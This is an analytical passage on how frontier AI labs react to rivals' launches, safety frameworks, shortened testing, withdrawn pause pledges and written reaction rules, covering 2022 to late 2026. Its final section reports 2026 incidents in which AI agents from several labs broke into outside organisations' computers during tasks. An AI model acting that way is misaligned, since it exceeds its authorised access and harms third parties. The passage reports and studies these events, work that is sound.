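Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put more emphasis on rivals. In a podcast interview quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he recalled a worry that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race", and called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive". He had sounded less certain in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, where he said he suspected it was the right thing to do but "not totally clear-cut". TIME noted that a race began anyway and that waiting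 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic expected its rivals' decisions to depend on its own and held back to avoid provoking a response, so it was not adjusting parametrically. A 2023 report on costly signals by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, included language model releases among its case studies. Costly signals are actions that reveal an actor's intentions because a bluffer would lose too much by taking them. Giving up months of revenue would qualify. But a signal has to reach its audience, and Anthropic published its explanation only after ChatGPT had come out.

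According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project reportedly spurred Sam Altman to order a chatbot that could be ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

OpenAI was apparently adjusting parametrically to a launch it expected from Anthropic, but which Anthropic, by its own account, had decided against. An early public statement from Anthropic might have eased the pressure, if OpenAI had believed it. Without one, OpenAI had to guess Anthropic's plans, and hurrying was the safer choice for a company that didn't want to come second.

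### Google's code red

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly stopped the work of several groups and reassigned them to respond to it. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month OpenAI launched GPT-4. *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, an article republished by the AI Now Institute, concludes that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". This is a reporter's inference, but it is well supported, since Google had kept its chatbot technology from the public for well over a year and then launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release.

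Google could have decided to release a chatbot without changing its view of the risks. Suppose that releasing one would cost it 10 in lost advertising revenue and earn it 4, so it holds the chatbot back. A rival's chatbot then takes 8 of that revenue whatever Google does. Releasing its own now costs Google only 2 more and still earns 4, so Google does better by releasing. This kind of restraint lasts only as long as every company shares it, because the first release reduces what the others lose by releasing.

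Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and was adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, seemed to enjoy provoking Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge on 7 February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*. Microsoft stood to win search users even if Google did nothing, so its launch could still count as parametric adjustment, and Google's reaction may have been only a side effect that pleased Nadella.

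### OpenAI forecasts its rivals' reactions

OpenAI considered its effect on rivals before it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's report on the model's tests and risks, has a section on what OpenAI called acceleration risk, the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and gradual improvement before the launch.

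OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access to the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would launching more quietly than with GPT-3. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet can have limited effect, especially when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview, is a likely example.

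In a second exercise, on international effects, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there. It also listed conditions that could speed up a race, such as government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the exchange of know-how among scientists. OpenAI described its forecasting methods as experimental, and the system card gives neither the size of the predicted effects nor the indicators used, so outsiders can't check the forecasts against what happened.

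OpenAI launched without waiting the extra six months. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but did not explain how it had weighed the forecast. Paying for the forecast is still strong evidence that the company was not purely parametric, because a company that took its rivals' plans as fixed would have had no reason to do so. The forecasters' advice also went against commercial interest, and the public outcome looked much the same as if nobody had consulted them. Release dates alone cannot show whether a lab ignores its effect on others or estimates that effect and accepts it.

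### Two clashes in 2024

On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that generates video. Google gave early access only to a limited group of developers and customers. OpenAI published sample videos and let only a small number of testers and artists use Sora, which it did not release to the public until December. The shared date is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI timed Sora to compete for attention, though it could easily have done so, since a company can move a demonstration of this kind to almost any day.

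Suppose four labs each launch eight times a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. For any given launch, the chance that at least one of the three rivals' 24 launches falls on the same day is 1 − (1 − 1/250)²⁴, or about 9 per cent. Over a year, each pair of labs can expect 8 × 8/250 = 0.256 shared days. Four labs form six pairs, so about 1.5 same-day launches a year would be expected even if no lab reacted to another. The chance of at least one in a year is nearly 80 per cent.

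On this basis, the timing of the Gemini 1.5 and Sora announcements could easily have been a coincidence. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave the other's plans as a reason for its announcement date.

The evidence of deliberate timing is better for GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date two months earlier, so only OpenAI could still choose its date in response to the other's. If a lab launches eight times a year at random, the chance of a launch on a particular day is about 3 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for deliberate timing, because commentators would have found a launch on the day of the conference, or the day after, just as suspicious.

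OpenAI probably took Google's conference into account, although it may only have wanted to reach reporters before they were busy covering Google. That would be pure parametric adjustment, since Google's date was fixed and OpenAI needed no response from Google. If OpenAI chose the day to spoil Google's event, it was counting a rival's loss as its own gain, which the players in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation never did.

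### Bringing launches forward

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and its performance surprised the industry. Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it impressive in a post on X on 27 January and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He said himself that the company would change its schedule in response to a rival, so the motive does not have to be inferred.

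It is harder to tell which releases Altman moved. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, on 31 January 2025, but he had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI had previewed the larger o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Without the original schedule, outsiders cannot tell whether April was early or late. The promise may have served partly to reassure customers and investors, and a company can make such a promise without changing its schedule.

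OpenAI had its own "code red" in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November to strong reviews. In early December, according to press reports, Altman used the phrase in a memo that told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Reporters connected the events. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told them the extra resources for ChatGPT had helped but were not why the model was coming out that week.

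The dates fit a faster schedule. OpenAI waited fourteen weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only four between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it also waited only four weeks between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, so the earlier short interval may have been part of a general increase in pace. A lab that launches eight times a year also has about a 40 per cent chance of launching something in any given 23-day period.

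Developing a model takes much longer than 23 days, so OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 from scratch in reply to Gemini 3. But it could have moved staff and computing power, released an earlier version of a model it was still improving, or ended some of its work sooner. Altman's memo was an adjustment to Google's success, whether or not the launch date was. OpenAI was now responding to Google, which ChatGPT had alarmed three years earlier.

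### The fifth of February

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, reportedly within minutes. Both companies were competing hard for programmers as customers, so either would have had a reason to draw attention away from the other's announcement. Releasing within minutes of each other is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it appears, because American labs often launch in the morning, Pacific time.

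This was at least the second shared release day within seven months. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download. Two shared days are close to the average of 1.5 a year that chance would produce, and about 44 per cent of years would have two or more by chance.

Labs don't in fact pick their days evenly from the working week. The release dates that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has collected show how strongly launches cluster. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all came out on a Thursday, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on a Tuesday. The fewer days the labs use, the more often they will collide by accident:

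| Days on which labs launch | Chance that a launch shares its day with a rival's | Same-day pairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 250 working days | 9% | 1.5 |
| Tuesday to Thursday (150 days) | 15% | 2.6 |
| Tuesday and Thursday (100 days) | 21% | 3.8 |

The frequency of same-day launches therefore gives no reason to think that the labs are reacting to one another, though they may be in individual cases. Business partners and journalists often know about a launch in advance, and a lab that hears of its rival's date can match it or avoid it. If only one of the two labs wants to share the day, one of them always has a reason to change its date. Scharpf and Mohr's criticism of Lindblom allows for such games without an equilibrium, but in practice this one ends when either lab launches.

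An event study would be a better test than counting clashes. It would count rival launches in the two weeks after each new model became the best available, and compare that with ordinary weeks. With 24 rival launches a year, there is about a 62 per cent chance of at least one in the ten working days after any given date. Across 17 such occasions, chance alone would therefore produce ten or eleven apparent responses. Researchers would need to find about 15 to make chance an unlikely explanation, since that many would occur by chance only roughly 2 per cent of the time. With so few events, they could detect only a strong effect, and they would miss a company that reacted by moving a launch from the sixth week to the fourth.

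Such a study would also have to allow for causes that affect every lab at once, which since June 2026 have included requests from the US government. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Two labs that submit models for testing in the same week may now release them in the same week without either reacting to the other.

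### How closely the labs match one another

Comparing models' capabilities is a second way to look for reactions. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

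These figures describe individual models, not companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but it often passed between two models from the same company. From 16 April to 18 November 2025, it went from o3 to o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, all made by OpenAI. OpenAI led for those seven months, although none of its models led for longer than about two months. A model's short time in the lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a rival company overtook its developer.

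Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty range around a single model's score often spans nine or ten points. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. After Epoch AI recalculated its scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change in the lead, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear increases.

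Some rival models have had very similar scores. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.8, compared with 153.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 149.8 for GPT-5.1. The two models released on 5 February 2026 scored 0.3 points apart. OpenAI may have set out to match Gemini, but similar scores can arise without any reaction, because the labs buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same methods. In The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart, GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both can be true, and neither requires labs to time their work around one another's releases.

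Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Epoch AI found that the best of these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from an average of three months in its October 2025 study. It counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When it instead required the open model to score higher, the gap was six months.

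The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased for commercial, competitive or safety reasons. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven.

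Anthropic first released Claude only after other developers had closed much of the gap with it. Less than a year later, Anthropic released the model that ended GPT-4's lead. By then OpenAI and Google were launching models regardless of what Anthropic did, so holding back would have hurt Anthropic more and slowed the others less than before.

### What a short lead is worth

Shorter leads could make the race less intense. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over its competitors has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer "winner-take-all". Models become more like a commodity, and the money goes to companies that adapt them to a customer's own data and procedures. Second place would then be tolerable, as in the race without a finish line that Askell and colleagues described, and a company could release a model a few weeks late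 without losing much.

The opposite argument is that delay has become riskier. Suppose that a finished model would take the lead today and its developer is considering two more weeks of testing. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks on average, at random times, there is about a 25 per cent chance that another one will do so during those two weeks. When a lead lasted a year on average, the risk was about 4 per cent. The developer may never take the lead, and so miss the attention that a new leader gets. It also has less time to recover the cost of training, because customers will be able to run a comparable open model themselves within four to six months.

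*Racing to the Precipice* combines the two arguments in its formula for the leader's safety level, which is lead divided by enmity, or Δ/e. A shorter lead pushes safety down, but if it also makes losing less painful, e falls, which pushes safety up. The race becomes safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. For example, if the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity falls from 1 to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If enmity falls only to 0.5, the safety level drops to 0.2.

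The companies' behaviour suggests that the stakes have not shrunk that much. OpenAI reportedly put off its advertising business in response to Gemini 3, which was the better model for three weeks. It would have been unlikely to do so if it thought second place was nearly as good as first. Perhaps its managers worried more about losing users than about their ranking, since people who move to another chatbot may not come back. They may also have believed that the present rounds decide who will be ahead when AI begins to do much of the research itself. In that case the race does have an end, and the value of leading at that point cannot be judged from today's short leads.

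## Safety testing and safety pledges under competition (2023 to mid-2026)

Most safety work, unlike launch dates, is not public. Developers publish policies and some test results, but outsiders rarely learn how many people ran the tests, how long they had or what they left out. Different parts of safety effort can also move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and mid-2026, frontier developers wrote more safety rules for themselves and added safeguards against misuse, while at least one reportedly gave its testers far less time.

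### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. A safety framework sets out which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining the lower levels in detail and leaving level 4 and above mostly undefined. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

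OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. Eight of the twenty companies had therefore not published one, although the deadline was February 2025.

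Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a race to the top, in which other companies would adopt similar policies that would become industry standards or shape the law (Anthropic, 2026). It was therefore not adjusting parametrically when it published the policy, because it wanted other companies to respond. Anthropic now considers its effort to encourage similar policies a success and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months.

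The order of publication does not prove that Anthropic caused the others to act. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and several companies may have been responding to that request. METR was also promoting such policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists British government guidance and METR's work in a footnote, alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, as part of the discussion that informed it.

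OpenAI provides better evidence in the footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those Anthropic introduced six months earlier. Anthropic also points to its classifiers, programs that screen user requests and model answers for dangerous content about biological and chemical weapons. It put these into full use in May 2025, and some other companies have since added similar ones. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, or their own models may have become capable enough to need the same protection.

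### What rivals left out

Copying a safety framework's structure is much easier than copying its strictness. In *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an early reader of the trial version of OpenAI's framework liked its structure but worried that OpenAI had set the danger thresholds far too high. The reader thought a system could "very plausibly kill everyone" without reaching the top level in any category.

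Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review it in some circumstances. A GovAI researcher found no comparable promises in Google's April 2026 framework, and noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google doesn't explain who can block a release. Google did raise other standards in that version by managing some risks from a lower level of capability and recommending stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals.

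Developers can also borrow ideas from one another that narrow their safety frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which require a plausible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI based those criteria partly on Meta's framework. It still restricts political uses of its products through other policies. Google moved in the opposite direction. Its February 2025 framework had no category for manipulation, but its 2026 framework has one, which Google calls exploratory.

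Google DeepMind and Anthropic both loosened their testing schedules. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. By February 2025 it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval from three months to six in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests when they should have been running more thorough ones and improving their methods. That may well be right, so a longer interval is weak evidence of less effort on testing.

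Governments have since begun to require frameworks, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how it meets such requirements, and xAI (2026) bases part of its framework on the European code. A company that publishes a framework today may simply be obeying the law. If the voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws, as both Anthropic and GovAI believe, the race to the top has helped create common rules. These rules work like the standing minimum in the two-lab example because they apply even when a company no longer cares what its rivals do.

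### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless and said that more capable models required more caution. The Financial Times linked the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

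OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Four days later it published its new framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

OpenAI spent the six months on safety research and on improving GPT-4 as well as on testing it, so the period is not a fair baseline. But automation would have to be remarkably effective to explain, on its own, a cut from 180 days to seven, or 96 per cent. If it made four fifths of the old work instantaneous, the rest would still take 36 days. OpenAI must also have run more of the work in parallel, started it earlier, or left some of it out.

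OpenAI's framework helps explain how a model could pass in days. Every model it covers goes through automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or long sessions with outside experts, take place when OpenAI's internal safety group requests them or the company wants to check that the automated tests still work. OpenAI can therefore release a model with low automated test scores without running a slower study on that model. Whether this is less safe depends on how well the proxies track real danger, and an outsider would need results from both the automated tests and the slower studies to judge.

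OpenAI attributed its faster releases to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models without a major new training run, and did not mention rivals. That explanation is compatible with competitive pressure, because a company that can release more often still chooses how often to do so, and rivals affect that choice. Automation may also be a response to competition.

A fast pace of releases can make testing less useful even when developers don't cut back on it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models gave real help with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that launches eight models a year will launch four more during a six-month study.

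### Late and missing system cards

System cards are the main way for outsiders to see what a developer tested. Three were late or missing in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a short model card in mid-April. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card on 20 August. xAI gave no detailed reason for the delay, but its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

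None of these explanations mentions a rival. The two late cards fit a hurried launch, since a company can release a model first and finish the paperwork afterwards. The missing card fits less well, because OpenAI had time to write one after the launch and chose not to. This suggests that it wanted to save effort on a model it considered low-risk. A late card means that people used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could check the tests, though the tests themselves may have been done on time.

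*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

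A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret, for good reason, scores badly on this method. The scores also cover only one period, so they cannot show whether companies kept fewer promises as competition grew. They do show that a pledge alone is a poor guide to what a company will disclose. Disclosure and testing time are separate parts of safety effort, so OpenAI could earn the top score despite the reports of shortened testing.

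### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures alone, which ended its general pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

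Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Adjusting to rivals' expected decisions is still parametric in Lindblom's sense, although Anthropic also hopes to change their behaviour through its example and lobbying.

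Anthropic gave further reasons that have less to do with rivals. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most of the quick biological tests and no one could show that they were truly dangerous. With such uncertain evidence, it struggled to persuade others to act, and governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

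Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It also reported that the level 3 safeguards, which it had introduced alone, had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the move away from hard commitments in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he expected it to upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. On this account, readers had mistaken a conditional pledge for a binding promise.

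Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that raises an alarm. The withdrawal of Anthropic's pledge to stop also gives rivals and governments less reason to believe any company's next pledge. Such a pledge can influence rivals only if they expect the company to keep it when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before having to act on it.

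The two-lab testing game, in which each lab copies half of its rival's changes and both end up with a payoff of 4, partly supports both sides of the argument over pledges. If lab A binds itself to four weeks of testing, B rises to three and A's payoff increases to almost 4.9. If A binds itself to six weeks, B rises to four, but A's payoff falls to 3.5. The more ambitious pledge therefore leaves A worse off than no pledge, even though it produces more testing at both labs. If B ignored A, any pledge above A's own target would only lower A's payoff. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much its rivals would have followed, and Anthropic published no estimate of that.

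### Three written reaction rules

Frontier developers rarely reveal how they would respond to one another, but three of them have written part of the answer into their frameworks:

| | Trigger | What changes | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous system "without instituting comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that danger, but must stay "more protective" than the rival | A public acknowledgement, and information to show that its safeguards are still stronger |
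| **Google, April 2026** | A similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards or security | Google may accept weaker safeguards against misuse, and security that will "match or exceed" that of comparable models | No public notice |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong safety case, or until it matches those rivals | A comparison with rivals, if their risks help to justify going ahead |

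By mid-2026, OpenAI did not appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause. Google could have used its rule without anyone outside the company knowing. Anthropic's clause applies only to models that could dramatically speed up research, and the company had not declared that any of its models met that standard.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI published its clause within days of the reports about shortened testing. The clause is more restrictive than that timing might suggest, because OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and a careless rival's at 4, OpenAI could go down only to just above 4. A rival with the same clause could not use that cut to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the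 two. Companies bound by this rule therefore cannot keep undercutting each other the way the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do. But how low they can all go depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model, which may have made no pledge.

OpenAI must also find that a cut in its safeguards does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. This condition becomes easier to meet as more developers reduce their safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success with any one unprotected model and can try several, with independent results. The first unprotected model creates a risk of 50 per cent, a second adds 25 percentage points, a third 12.5 and a fourth about 6, so the fourth developer can argue that its cut matters little. If all four then restored perfect safeguards, the risk would disappear, but one developer doing so alone would reduce it only from about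 94 per cent to 87.5 per cent.

In its ordinary reviews, OpenAI's safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The company's duty to announce an adjustment does not clearly extend to this practice.

Google reasons similarly but sets itself fewer conditions. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, it expects its own release to add little risk. Its rule is narrower for models that could accelerate AI research or undermine human control. For these, Google compares its security with that of rivals but does not list rivals' weaker deployment safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

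The wording of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has become firmer in one place and more permissive in another. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The corresponding passage in the September version omits that warning. The framework also gives an example of when Google might lower its recommended security. In February 2025 the example was a model no more capable than others that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. By April 2026 Google had replaced the condition about severe risks, and the example was a model no more capable than others with weaker security.

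Anthropic's rule resembles how the leader behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, who can take more precautions when the runner-up is further behind. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. It also promises to delay if every close rival has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the Oxford model.

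The requirement that all close rivals be careful is hard to meet. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had. A milder provision sets up a small race to the top. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

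In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this wording, and the company describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. The addition leaves Anthropic free to pause, but rivals cannot rely on it to do so because it has promised only to consider it. Anthropic's internal approval requirement may be a stronger check. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report.

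### Telling rivalry from other causes

A company may shorten its testing because a rival is about to launch, because it has found faster methods, because it wants to save money, or because it no longer considers a risk serious. A log of tests would help distinguish these reasons. If faster methods explain the change, the company would probably still test for the same dangers, but in fewer days. If it is under pressure from rivals, it would tend to drop slow tests, especially before launches that compete with a rival's, or to test an early version of the model and release a later one. Outside evaluators could plant known flaws in a model and see whether the shorter process finds as many as the longer one did.

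A company that is cutting costs should reduce expensive tests even when no rival is close. It would keep an inexpensive expert panel that takes three weeks, which a company racing a rival might drop. Comparing how a company tests its flagship and minor models would also help distinguish cost-cutting from racing, since flagships usually face more competition over timing.

A changed view of risk is harder to identify, because a company can always give a reason for it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated the level 3 safeguards. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This is plausible, and Anthropic did not cite competition. But an outsider can't easily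 tell whether the company had changed its judgement about insiders or could not meet the requirement in time. The argument would have been much more convincing if Anthropic had published it six months earlier, before any model needed the safeguards.

The best way to test whether time pressure made developers drop slow studies would be to remove the pressure and see whether they resume them. The American government's voluntary 30-day testing period partly does this. If developers use those days to resume the studies, the pressure to launch was probably why they had dropped them. If they run the same automated tests and wait for the month to end, then either the faster methods really had replaced the old ones or the companies no longer thought the old ones worth doing.

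## Unilateral restraint and whether rivals matched it (April to December 2026)

Between April and December 2026, frontier developers held back finished models, stopped training and postponed new runs, usually without any agreement that rivals would do the same. Rivals quickly copied promises about outside oversight, but examples of a company slowing down because another had are much harder to find.

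### Holding back Mythos

In April Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is generally hostile to Anthropic, quotes him.

Since 2024, a model that took first place on Epoch AI's index had typically kept it for about seven weeks. If developers had held these models back for four months, most would have lost the lead before the public could use them. Like a team with a large lead in *Racing to the Precipice*, Anthropic could wait because it was further ahead than usual.

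Other companies also restricted access to strong models in the following months, but probably not in response to Anthropic. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, reportedly at the US government's request. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access on 30 September, nearly six months after Mythos Preview, and by then it had its own security incident to consider. The restriction did not delay the rest of the Gemini 4 family for long. Google rolled out four of these models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that mostly collects criticism of Anthropic.

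A limited release also leaves much of the race unaffected, because the developer can keep using the model for its own research and rivals who know it exists have a target to match.

### Pauses after the agent incidents

The next round of restraint followed a series of accidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its system had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident in August. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had got into three companies during a test in May.

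Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training the same month, Axios reported. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

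Two leading companies paused within weeks of each other, but the timing does not show that either matched the other, because each had just found its own agents attacking outsiders and had reason enough to pause regardless of its rival. To show that one pause caused another, we would need a company that paused without having had an incident of its own. Amodei asked for this kind of behaviour when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Parametric adjustment could work well here, because a company can take a rival's accident as given and fix the same weakness before it has an accident too.

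OpenAI's September pause is a better test of whether rivals follow, since it was public and expensive. It didn't keep rival models off the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while Google was launching Gemini 4. The companies had presumably been preparing these models for months, so the launches aren't evidence that either company set out to exploit the pause.

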